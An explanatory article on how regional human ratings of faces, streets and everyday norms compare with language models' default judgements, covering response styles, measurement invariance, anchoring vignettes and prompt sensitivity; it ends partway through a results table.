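# Regional human ratings and the default judgements of language models

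## Ratings, regional samples and default judgements

In cross-cultural rating studies, people in different parts of the world judge the same faces, streets, texts or acts, and researchers compare their answers. Researchers have also begun to compare these answers with those of language models. In the simplest case, a researcher shows a photograph of a street to a few hundred people in each of two regions and asks how safe the street looks, from 0 to 100. The average rating is 68 in region A and 60 in region B. The researcher then gives a model the same photograph and question, without naming a region, and it answers 61.

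This does not show that the model judges streets as people in region B do, partly because one photograph is too little to go on, and partly because of what the model may return when the prompt does name a region. These numbers are invented, and real gaps between regions can be narrow. *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (Quintana, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences between countries when 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States compared street photographs. The differences were smaller for safety than for most other qualities.

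### The terms

The question "How safe does this street look?" asks for an *evaluative rating*, a number or label that expresses an appraisal rather than a fact someone could check, such as whether the street has a bench. A model's rating of how safe the street feels can be right or wrong only relative to some group of people. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) separated visible attributes from appraisals in a set of 100 Montreal street scenes, which 12 local participants had annotated. It tested seven vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Most of them agreed with the participants better on visible attributes than on appraisals.

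An *item* is one thing to judge, together with the exact wording of the question about it. That wording can be ambiguous. Quintana and colleagues, following common practice, did not define "safe", so one rater may have been thinking of crime and another of traffic. If raters in two regions answer such an item differently, they may disagree about the street, or they may have interpreted the question differently.

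The *scale* is the set of answers that raters may give. It runs from 0 to 100 in some studies and from −2.5 to 2.5 in others. Sometimes raters only pick the safer-looking of two pictures, and the researchers compute scores from these choices. Groups can also differ in how they use a scale, for instance in how readily they choose answers at its ends.

A *regional sample* is a group of human raters from one country or world region. It rarely represents the region well. Quintana and colleagues recruited Chilean raters in Santiago and American raters in San Francisco and Santa Clara. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated everyday behaviour, drew mostly on university students. "People in region A" therefore means the people in region A who took part.

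A *default judgement* is the rating or description that a model gives when the prompt names no country, culture or type of person. Some researchers call this the neutral or unconditioned response. "Default" is safer because the studies set out to test whether the response is neutral. A *regional framing* is a prompt that asks the model to answer for, or as, people from a named region.

Psychologists use the acronym *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the populations they have studied most often, which turn out to be unusual in several respects, including individualism and trust in strangers. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) applied the term to language models. They objected to technical reports that described models as performing or responding like "humans", because the claim means little without specifying which humans.

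### Level, spread and order

When there is more than one photograph, two sets of ratings can agree in more than one way. The table gives invented safety scores for five photographs, from people in region A and from three models.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in region A | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
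| Model X | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 | 65 | 60 |
| Model Y | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Model Z | 35 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 65 | 50 | 60 |

Model X differs from the people only in *level*. Its scores have the same order and spacing as theirs, but each is 15 points too high. Model Y has the right level and order but the wrong *spread*. Its scores are too close to the middle, so the worst street looks tolerable and the best one ordinary. Model Z gets the *order* wrong. It uses the same five scores as the people, so its average and spread match theirs exactly, but it assigns them to the wrong photographs, and the correlation between its scores and the human ones is zero.

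An average that matches the human average therefore doesn't rule out Model Z, and a high correlation alone doesn't rule out X or Y. A score for a single photograph is even less informative because it gives only a level, so the 61 in the opening example could have come from any of these models.

The same three properties do not always go together in real data. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models estimate how people in each of the 90 societies of the everyday-norms survey would rate 150 scenarios, each a behaviour in a particular situation. Here spread and order are measured across societies instead of photographs. For a given scenario, spread is how far apart the societies' ratings are, and order is which societies are more accepting.

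Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the survey's average level, with estimates 0.19 points too low on average on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5, while GPT-5.4's were 0.64 points too low. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least accurate at ordering the societies, with an average correlation of 0.23, just behind GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, with 0.33. All four models were similar in spread, making the differences between societies less than half as large as the survey found. A ranking of the models by accuracy would therefore depend on whether it was based on level, order or spread.

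### Two questions about a default

Suppose the researcher with the single photograph now uses regional framings, asking the model to answer as people in each region would. The model returns 62 for region A and 56 for region B. Its default answer was 61, which is one point from its answer for region A and five points from its answer for region B. However, the default is closer to the actual ratings from region B, where people gave 60, a difference of one point, than to those from region A, where people gave 68, a difference of seven.

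Researchers can compare a model's default judgements with the answers it gives when asked to answer for a region, and this requires no human raters. Finding out whether the defaults are close to what people in that region answer requires a regional sample. The first comparison can stand in for the second only if the model's answers for the region match those of people there, which is open to doubt.

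Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, studied mainly the former question, using three vision-language models and 3,000 street images from around the world. The models' default answers were closer to their answers under a framing for Europe and Northern America than to those under the other regional framings. Zhao and colleagues treat Europe and Northern America as a "diagnostic position" in the model's own space of answers, not as the truth about how streets look.

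Eriksson and colleagues had four models rate the 150 scenarios with no society named, and measured how far each model's default ratings lay from its own estimates for each of the 90 societies. The United States was the closest of the 90 in three models and second closest in the fourth. Ranked by closeness to the average of the other societies, the American estimates came between 40th and 81st, depending on the model, so the defaults were not close to the United States simply because the models estimated it to be an average country.

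The researchers then replaced the models' estimates with the survey ratings that people in the 90 societies had actually given. Ratings from the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness to the default, depending on the model, so they were always in the closest third but never the closest. Calling these defaults American is therefore much less accurate as a description of Americans' actual ratings than of the models' estimates of them.

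In an older study, Atari and colleagues gave an early GPT model the questions of the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes, and compared its answers directly with those of people in 65 nations. The resemblance fell steeply as a nation's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70 over the 49 nations for which they had a measure of that distance. This does not contradict the newer result, because attitudes to religion or politics are a different subject from the acceptability of flirting at work, and the models are several generations apart. But the two results show that we cannot assume findings for one kind of item hold for another.

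### Why a default may have a cultural location

A default judgement has a cultural location if, by either comparison, it is closer to some regions than to others. The usual explanation starts with training. Developers first train a model to predict text, or text and images, from an enormous collection, then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Either stage could favour some regions.

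Language models' training text is mostly English. Developers rarely publish the proportions, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them by having models generate 100,000 stretches of text without a prompt and counting the languages. For Llama 2, whose developers published figures, the method ranked the languages in much the same order. English makes up an estimated 92.3% of the training text of Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% of that of Google's Gemma 3, and even 73.4% of that of Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. By comparison, it makes up 43.0% of their sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

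People write in English in Lagos and Mumbai as well as in Chicago. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) narrow down where English text comes from a little. They counted American and British spellings and words in six large text collections and found that the American forms were more common in all six. But a writer's spelling and vocabulary don't show what they think about streets.

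*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) uses captions that mention a place to identify the countries represented in three datasets commonly used to train image models. Among the English captions, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the images, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share closely follows its economic output. The shares also depend heavily on the caption's language, with South America's rising to 26.4% among Spanish captions in one of the datasets. A model that learns what "a house" looks like mainly from English captions will therefore have few South American examples to learn from.

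In the later stage, human raters choose the answer they prefer from two or more, and the developers train the model towards that kind of answer, so the model picks up the raters' tastes. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) offers some direct evidence. Models trained on women's feedback produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's, across seven model architectures. The study split its raters by gender, politics and ethnicity but not by region, so it remains an inference that raters' regions also affect the model.

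The later stage also shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after it, on cases where a person's own preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Llama moved towards allowing the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norm. Raters can also teach a model less when the answers they choose from are nearly the same. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that this is usually the case, because models' default responses are very similar.

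Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) point out in *LLMs and Cultural Values* that it is unclear how much each stage contributes. They put 63 questions about values to ten models and found that the answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whichever country the model came from. Takase and Honda estimate that Japanese makes up less than 2% of the training text of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, so the amount of text in a language cannot fully explain this pattern.

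### Who uses such ratings

Some social scientists have proposed replacing human participants with language models, which Atari and colleagues discuss with some scepticism. A model with Model Y's faults might do tolerably well in a study within one country, since it gets the order right. But in a study that compares countries, the spread and order across countries are the result. A model that halves the differences between societies would lead the researcher to report that they are more alike than they are.

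City planners and urban researchers are a second group of users. Mushkani lists streetscape auditing, mapping and public consultation among the tasks for which people now use vision-language models. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) derives a safety label for each street image from a written caption, for use in planning walking routes. Model X's constant error would not affect a choice between two parallel streets, because that choice depends only on which one scores higher. The error would do harm if a city spent its lighting budget only on streets that scored below a threshold such as 50. In the invented table, two of the five streets fall below 50 by the residents' ratings, but only one does by Model X's.

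Developers face the same problem with thresholds when they use models to label text as toxic or unsafe. Mushkani notes that judgements of toxicity vary with annotators' identities and beliefs, and that systems built on those judgements reflect a particular perspective. A filter that blocks every comment above a fixed score depends on the level of the model's scores. If raters in one country find a remark offensive and raters in another find it blunt, that level determines whether the remark stays up in both countries.

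## What studies of human raters show about regional differences

Researchers have measured regional disagreement most extensively in judgements of faces. Much of that work starts from a 2008 study in which the psychologists Oosterhof and Todorov had American raters judge 66 faces on 13 traits, such as caring, mean and intelligent. Two dimensions summarised most of the ratings. The first, *valence*, is roughly how well-meaning a person looks, and ratings of trustworthiness capture it best. The second, *dominance*, is roughly how capable the person looks of doing harm.

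### Faces in 11 world regions

Jones and colleagues (2021), in *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?*, tested whether the model holds outside the West. Through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run the same study in many countries, they collected ratings from 11,570 people in 41 countries, grouped into 11 world regions. Participants saw photographs of 120 people, with equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and Latin faces. Half were women, and all had a neutral expression and wore a grey T-shirt. Each participant rated every face on one trait, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very"), and then rated them all again.

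For each region, the researchers averaged the ratings of each face on each trait, producing a table of 120 faces by 13 traits. They then repeated the original principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the traits that captures as much of the variation between faces as possible, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left. In the 2008 analysis, the first component accounted for 63% of the variance and correlated at 0.94 with trustworthiness, while the second accounted for 18% and correlated at 0.93 with dominance.

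Jones and colleagues counted this pattern as present in a region if each of those two correlations was above 0.7, and if trustworthiness and dominance each correlated below 0.5 with the other component. Ten of the 11 regions met these criteria. Eastern Europe did not, because dominance correlated at 0.60 with the valence component. Nine regions also had a small third component, which the original study had not counted.

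A second analysis gave much less uniform results. This exploratory factor analysis let the dimensions correlate and rotated them so that each trait belonged mainly to one. It again produced valence and dominance from the 2008 data, but in the new data it produced more than two factors in every region, and no region met the criteria. Trustworthiness had a weight of 0.84 on the first factor in Eastern Europe, 0.40 in Western Europe and only 0.18 in the Middle East.

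The two results are compatible. People who look trustworthy also tend to look caring, responsible and intelligent, so a first component that has to capture as much of the variation in ratings as possible will be a general good-to-bad dimension almost anywhere. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, which favours dominance because it follows the good-to-bad order less closely than most traits do. If the dimensions may correlate, the general one can split into related parts, such as looking kind and looking capable, and where it splits can differ between regions. Two earlier studies of Chinese raters, which Jones and colleagues cite, found a second dimension of capability instead of dominance.

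However, the United States and Canada also failed the second test, even though the original raters were American. Region therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The new study used different faces, and the second analysis used a different rule for deciding how many dimensions to keep.

Both analyses examine which traits go together, not whether people agree about particular faces. Raters in two regions could rank the 120 faces quite differently on trustworthiness and still show the same two dimensions, as long as the faces each group found trustworthy also looked caring to that group. One region's ratings could also be higher on average than the other's without changing the dimensions.

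People may learn locally which traits go together. In *Personality Across World Regions Predicts Variability in the Structure of Face Impressions*, Oh, Martin and Freeman (2022) compared 42 world regions and found that differences in the structure of face impressions followed differences in residents' actual personalities. For example, if sociable people in a region tend to be responsible, raters there may expect a sociable-looking face to belong to a responsible person.

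### Streets in five countries

In the street survey by Quintana and colleagues, each participant compared 50 pairs of photographs, five for each of ten questions. Six questions, common in such research, asked which street looked safer, livelier, wealthier, more beautiful, more boring or more depressing. The other four asked which looked greener, better for walking, better for cycling or nicer to live near. The 400 photographs came from Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco, and the participants did not learn which city they were looking at. The researchers turned the choices into scores from 0 to 10.

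Median scores were close across countries for all six of the common questions, and nearly the same for safety and depressingness.

The design makes some of this closeness inevitable. Whenever one street wins a comparison, another loses it, so a country's average score hardly depends on how safe its people find streets in general. If Nigerians found all 400 streets safer than Dutch people did, the scores would not show it. Quintana and colleagues warn that the scores are valid only within the pool of ratings that produced them. The survey can therefore detect regional differences in how people rank streets, but it can barely detect differences in how highly they rate them overall. Even the rankings are not very precise, because each photograph appeared in about 25 comparisons per question, or only about five per country.

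The differences are larger when participants' ratings of their own city are compared with their ratings of the other four. On average, Chileans rated Santiago 0.48 standard deviations less beautiful than the other cities, the largest gap in the survey. Nigerians rated Abuja 0.39 standard deviations less beautiful than the other cities but 0.36 less boring, and Americans rated San Francisco 0.31 standard deviations safer. These gaps don't measure disagreement between countries, because people from every country may have found the Santiago photographs less beautiful. Isolating the effect of being a resident would require comparing Chileans' scores for Santiago with other people's.

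### Agreement about attractiveness

Researchers have reported agreement across cultures most often for attractiveness. Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000), in *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?*, combined earlier studies in 11 meta-analyses and concluded that raters agree about who is attractive, both within and across cultures. The evidence is narrower than that conclusion. *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences* (2014) points out that most of the cross-cultural studies of adults compared ethnic groups living in the same country, who see many of the same faces and films.

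Studies of people in different countries also find agreement. In *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* (2019), people in countries including Sweden, Turkey, India, Brazil and Cameroon rated the same Czech faces. The researchers correlated the faces' average scores between each pair of countries and found the ratings relatively constant. But in *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* (2026), correlations for women's attractiveness were 0.13 higher between groups of raters from the same country than between groups from different countries. For women's trustworthiness, the gap was only 0.06 and not clearly different from zero. Heavy social media users did not agree across countries more than light users did.

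All these figures are correlations, so they leave open whether one country's raters find everyone better-looking than another's do.

*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) argues that some of the literature also exaggerates how far individuals agree. Researchers often cite a high Cronbach's alpha as evidence that taste is shared. This statistic estimates how closely a group's average ratings would correlate with those of another group of the same size, and it rises with the number of raters. If the ratings of 80 people correlate with one another at only 0.10 on average, alpha is still about 0.90.

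In the Accelerator's face data, alpha for attractiveness was 0.99 among 224 raters in the United States and Canada, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.33 between two raters. Among the 38 African raters, who came from three countries, alpha was 0.87 and the implied correlation was about 0.15. The average ratings in both regions are fairly dependable, but individual raters disagreed a great deal.

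### Shared and individual taste

Hönekopp proposed a way to measure that disagreement. Every rater judges every face twice, a week apart, so the analysis can separate stable preferences from passing whims. It divides the variance in the ratings into several parts. *Shared taste* is the part that comes from the faces, since certain people get high ratings from nearly everyone. *Individual taste* is the part that comes from particular raters' stable reactions to particular faces, such as when Anne rates Mary higher than others do both times. A third part comes from raters who give higher or lower ratings to all faces.

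*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) reported a variance of 1.179 from faces and 0.677 from individual raters' reactions to particular faces. The share of individual taste is the second figure divided by the sum of the two, or 36%. If raters who give low scores overall really do find people less attractive, the variance from raters' overall scoring levels, 0.260, also counts as individual taste, and the share rises to 44%. The often-quoted split of 60% shared taste and 40% individual taste comes from the midpoint of 36% and 44%.

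| Study | Raters | Faces | Individual taste, leaving out raters' general level | Individual taste, including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leder and colleagues | Women, mostly students in Vienna | 100 White men | 36% | 44% |
| Hönekopp, experiment 1 | 31 White people in Münster | 77 White people | 49% | 57% |
| Hönekopp, experiment 2 | 31 Asian, Black and White people, mostly in Münster | 60 Asian, Black and White people | 56% | 65% |
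| Hönekopp, experiment 3 | 100 students in Chemnitz | 54 White people | 44% | 57% |

Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, attribute the 60/40 split to both researchers, but Hönekopp's own figures are closer to 50/50. HealthDay's *Science Probes Why Beauty Is In Eye of the Beholder* (2015) reports a similar later estimate, that people's preferences for faces agree about 50% and disagree about 50%.

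The split between shared and individual taste depends on the faces and the trait being rated, so no single number should be expected. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces of middling attractiveness, the individual share rose to 84% on average. It fell to 35% when he used only the most and least attractive faces. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018), raters judging whether unfamiliar faces looked masculine or feminine agreed with each other (0.79) nearly as well as with their own earlier ratings (0.87). For dominance the figures were 0.37 and 0.62, so individual taste mattered much more.

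These percentages do not measure differences between regions. If half the people in each of two regions like beards and half dislike them, individual tastes vary considerably, but the two regional averages for a bearded face are the same. The regions would differ as much as possible, with no disagreement within either, if everyone in region A liked beards and everyone in region B disliked them. Leder and colleagues could not have found a regional difference because their raters came, in effect, from one region.

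Pooling groups of raters doesn't solve this problem, because the method counts any difference between the groups as individual taste. Hönekopp's second experiment included Asian and Black raters who had grown up outside Germany, and the share attributed to individual taste was only seven or eight points higher than in the first experiment. Raters preferred faces of their own race, giving them an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.3 for other faces. But the Asian and Black raters had lived in Germany for two years on average, so this is a weak test of regional differences.

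Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, used about 2.6 million of the Accelerator's ratings to separate variation between individual raters from variation between regions. Averaged across the 13 traits, about 29% of the variance came from individual raters' general tendency to rate high or low, and about 16% from their reactions to particular faces. Country and region accounted for 3.2%, including both general tendencies and reactions to particular faces. A second dataset, with 7,007 raters in 41 countries, showed the same pattern.

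That 3.2% is a share of the variance in single ratings, so a typical cultural deviation is its square root, about 0.18 standard deviations. If ratings on the nine-point scale have a standard deviation of two points, this is about a third of a point. Knowing where a person comes from therefore helps very little in predicting how that person will rate a face.

Individual tastes largely cancel out in a regional average. With 100 raters, random variation between them leaves the average for one face uncertain by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. A cultural deviation of 0.18 is often detectable with that many raters, but not in the Accelerator's smallest groups. After exclusions, only 16 people in the United Kingdom rated aggressiveness, and only 15 in Central America and Mexico rated how weird the faces looked.

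### When a gap in averages is not a gap in judgement

A reliable gap between two averages, such as the 68 and 60 for the street photograph in the opening example, can have causes other than a difference in judgement. One possible cause is a difference in how raters use the scale. For example, some raters are more prone to *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. Acquiescence raises ratings of both "This street looks safe" and "This street looks dangerous", so researchers can detect it by asking both.

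*Extreme responding* is a preference for the ends of the rating scale, and *middle responding* is a preference for its centre. Suppose raters in regions A and B judge every street alike, but raters in A place their answers a fifth further from the midpoint of 50. A street rated 90 in B gets 98 in A, and one rated 20 in B gets 14 in A. Region A therefore gives good streets higher ratings than B does and bad streets lower ones, only because its raters use the scale differently.

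People in different countries use rating scales differently. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than Canadians and Americans, while Americans chose the extremes most often. The differences were small, and correcting for them did not change how the countries compared on average. But a small bias may matter more where the cultural differences are also small, as in ratings of faces.

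Someone who gives every face a low rating may be a strict marker or may find few people attractive, and the ratings alone don't show which. Hönekopp therefore looked at how long raters spent on each face. People generally look longer at attractive faces, and raters who gave higher ratings overall also looked somewhat longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. At least part of the difference between generous and strict raters was therefore a difference in how attractive they found the faces. The same may be true of regions, in which case a correction that removes all differences in average rating would also remove some differences in judgement.

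The wording of a question can also change the average rating. Leder and colleagues asked half of their participants how attractive they found the faces, and the other half how attractive other people would find them. The average was 2.97 on a seven-point scale for the first group and 3.79 for the second, but the two groups' average ratings of the faces correlated at 0.98, so the order of the faces barely changed. A translation that shifts the meaning of a question in a similar way can produce what looks like a national difference.

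To limit this problem, Jones and colleagues gave their raters dictionary definitions of the traits, but their definition of "dominant" as "strong and important" is rather flattering. In the 2008 study, dominant-looking faces tended to fall slightly on the bad side of the valence dimension. In the new study, they fell on the good side, or at least not on the bad side, in all 11 regions, including the United States and Canada. The definition may have caused this change, but the faces were also different. Because the change appeared in every region, wording or materials are likelier explanations than culture.

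The choice of participants also affects comparisons between countries. Students in one country and office workers in another differ in age and income as well as nationality. Quintana and colleagues used the same market-research firm in all five countries and balanced their samples by age and gender. Even so, they drew Nigerian participants from the whole country and American ones from two places in California, and balanced incomes in only three of the countries. In their American sample, the lowest income group gave different safety scores from the other income groups. A gap between two countries could therefore result from different proportions of poor people in their samples.

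Another problem is that people judge by comparison with what is around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) called this the *reference-group effect* in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* Experts on the two cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning they put more weight on the group, but questionnaires did not show this difference. When answering "I put my group first", a Japanese person may compare themselves with other Japanese people, and a Canadian with other Canadians, so both may place themselves near the middle. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed participants' comparison group. It was also larger between people of different cultural backgrounds within one country than between people in different countries, presumably because people in one country share a standard of comparison.

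Quintana and colleagues suggest that Dutch people may similarly mark down streets elsewhere because they are used to excellent cycle paths. This would affect ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 more than it affects the study's own method, in which participants hold both streets in a pair to the same standard. It is also debatable whether the effect would be an error. A Canadian who underestimates how individualistic Canadians are has got a fact wrong, whereas a Dutch cyclist who finds a Chilean street unpleasant because Amsterdam is better has given an honest appraisal, which a planner in Amsterdam may want.

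### Measurement invariance

One way to check whether ratings from two regions are comparable is to ask several questions about the same quality and see whether the answers fit together in the same way in both. Researchers call this *measurement invariance*. For streets, the questions might be how safe a street looks, how willing you would be to walk there at night, and how willing you would be to let a child walk there. The usual model treats each rating as a sum:

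rating = starting point + slope × underlying judgement + error

The underlying judgement is how safe the rater really finds the street. The slope is how strongly a question responds to that judgement, and the starting point is the rating a person would give if the judgement were zero. The researcher then tests three conditions in turn, each stricter than the one before:

1. *Configural invariance*: the same questions belong together in both regions.
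2. *Metric invariance*: each question has the same slope in both regions, so a given change in judgement moves the rating by the same amount.
3. *Scalar invariance*: each question also has the same starting point in both regions.

At each step, the researcher forces the relevant numbers to be equal across regions. The condition fails if the model then fits the data noticeably worse.

Comparing averages requires all three. Suppose the slope is 10 and the underlying judgement is 1.8 in both regions, but the starting point is 50 in region A and 42 in region B. The average rating is then 50 + 18 = 68 in A and 42 + 18 = 60 in B. This is the gap from the opening example, and here it comes entirely from the different starting points. They would not affect a correlation across streets within each region.

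In the Accelerator's second analysis, the number of factors in each region differed from the number in the original study. The analysis therefore failed its first condition, and Jones and colleagues concluded that they could not validly compare the weights of the traits as they had planned.

The test has little data to use when there is only one question per street, and many rating studies ask only one. It can also miss a bias that affects all the questions equally. If raters in region A add eight points to every answer, the answers are still fully consistent with each other, and the extra points appear in the model as a higher underlying judgement. Detecting such a bias requires comparing the answers with something outside the questions.

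### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed using *anchoring vignettes* for this purpose. These are short descriptions of imaginary people or situations, and they are the same in every country. Participants first rate themselves, or something of their own, and then rate the vignettes on the same scale. The researcher records only where each participant's first rating falls among their ratings of the vignettes.

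In an invented example, residents of two regions rate the safety of their own street from 1 to 5. They also rate two imaginary streets. Street 1 had several robberies last year, and half its lamps are broken. Street 2 had one robbery, and most of its lamps work.

| | Own street | Street 1 | Street 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical resident of region A | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Typical resident of region B | 3 | 1 | 2 |

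Region A's streets look safer on the raw ratings, by 4 to 3. The two vignettes give five positions for comparing a local street with the imaginary ones: below street 1, level with street 1, between the two, level with street 2, and above street 2. The resident of A places the local street between the two, in the third position, but the resident of B places theirs above both, in the fifth, so the ranking reverses. Region B's residents use a stricter standard, and give a 2 to a street that gets a 5 in region A.

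King, Murray and colleagues reported a real reversal of this kind. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese participants reported having more say than Mexican participants did, although Mexico had recently voted out a party that had governed for about seven decades. After the researchers used the vignettes to adjust the answers, the Mexican participants ranked higher.

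The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. It fails if, for example, residents of region B are strict about imaginary streets but, out of local pride, lenient about their own. *Vignette equivalence* means that people everywhere understand a vignette as describing the same situation. If "robbery" suggests a snatched phone in region A and an armed attack in region B, the residents of B imagined more dangerous streets, so their low ratings of the vignettes do not show a stricter standard, and the reversal in the table may be false.

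The evidence on these assumptions is mixed. In *Validating the Use of Anchoring Vignettes for the Correction of Response Scale Differences in Subjective Questions*, Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2011) compared Irish students' assessments of their own drinking with how much they reported drinking. Correcting with vignettes brought the two closer, which supports response consistency. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions on the ratings older people in England gave their own physical and mental abilities. They rejected both, though a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental abilities.

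*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) is the most relevant test for comparisons between countries. It examined health vignettes from surveys of more than 50,000 people in ten countries. Response consistency held up fairly well, but vignette equivalence did not, as people in different countries and social classes seemed to see different levels of health in the same descriptions. For cross-cultural work, this is more damaging than a failure of response consistency because the vignettes themselves add a cultural difference.

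Vignettes also work less well in studies where everyone rates the same items, such as faces or street photographs. They were designed for questions in which each person rates something different, such as their own health, so that only the vignettes are common to everyone. Suppose region A gives a street photograph 68 for safety and region B gives it 60. Researchers can use a vignette describing a street to tell whether B is generally stricter only if people in both regions find the described street equally safe. But the study was meant to find out whether people in the two regions find the same streets equally safe. Researchers would need anchors on which they had other reasons to expect agreement, and those are hard to find for judgements such as safety or beauty.

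## How a model's default judgement is obtained and how stable it is

The wording of a question, the rating scale and the choice of participants can all change the average human rating even if nobody's judgement changes. A model study has no participants to choose, but the researcher's other choices, including the wording, the scale, the language of the prompt and the number of runs, can each change the model's default judgement.

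### Three requests

A researcher can ask a model about a street photograph in three ways:

1. "How safe is this street?"
2. "How would an average person rate the safety of this street?"
3. "How would people in Nigeria rate the safety of this street?"

The third is a regional framing. The first two both give a default judgement, but the first elicits an appraisal and the second elicits a prediction about other people. Studies often treat them as interchangeable, although the answers can differ. For example, someone who grew up in a rough neighbourhood can find a street safe and still expect most people to be nervous there.

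In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. The models could answer only yes or no, so the study would have missed smaller differences, such as a few points on a scale from 0 to 100.

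The model's answers also depend on how the prompt describes the people whose responses it should predict. *ChronoCulture* (2026) replaced its original instruction to Llama 3.3 with a request to estimate either the results of a nationally representative survey or the answers of 100 adults. These changes moved the model's answers by an average of 0.069 and 0.060 respectively, more than 20 times as far as rerunning the same prompt (0.0026).

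Some researchers also give the model a role. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, opened every prompt with "You are a human being", which is closer to the second request than to the first. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) told models to pretend to be American voters, then asked again without the role. Agreement between the two sets of answers was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the prompt asked for answers "as an LLM", several models refused to take a position. Reporting only that the prompt named no country therefore doesn't specify which default the study measured.

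### The experiments in *Randomness, Not Representation*

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much apparently trivial choices change the cultural leanings that models seem to have. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all now several generations old. They set the temperature to 0, so that a model nearly always picks the most probable next word, and averaged three runs of each prompt.

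Their first experiment used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. The researchers reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number, neither of which changes what the question means. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Listing "not at all important" first instead of last could therefore move a model's answers further than a typical country's answers lie from the average of all the countries.

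The second experiment was indirect. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six contrasts. The five models then rated the letters under different conditions:

- In the *comparative* format, a model rated its preference between two letters from 1 to 5. In the *absolute* format, it rated each letter separately and the researchers took the difference.
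- The scale had four, five or six points.
- The prompt either asked for two or three sentences of reasoning or asked for the rating alone.
- The model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

The table gives the size of each effect. An asterisk marks those that chance would produce less than once in a hundred times.

| Contrast between the letters | Comparative or absolute | 4, 5 or 6 points | With or without reasoning | Role |
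|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist or collectivist | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.178 | 0.293* |
| Indulgent or restrained | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.487* | 0.064 |
| Long-term or short-term | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.770* | 0.367* |
| Masculine or feminine | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.283* | 0.088 |
| More or less accepting of hierarchy | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.015 | 0.106 |
| More or less averse to uncertainty | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.298 | 0.338* |

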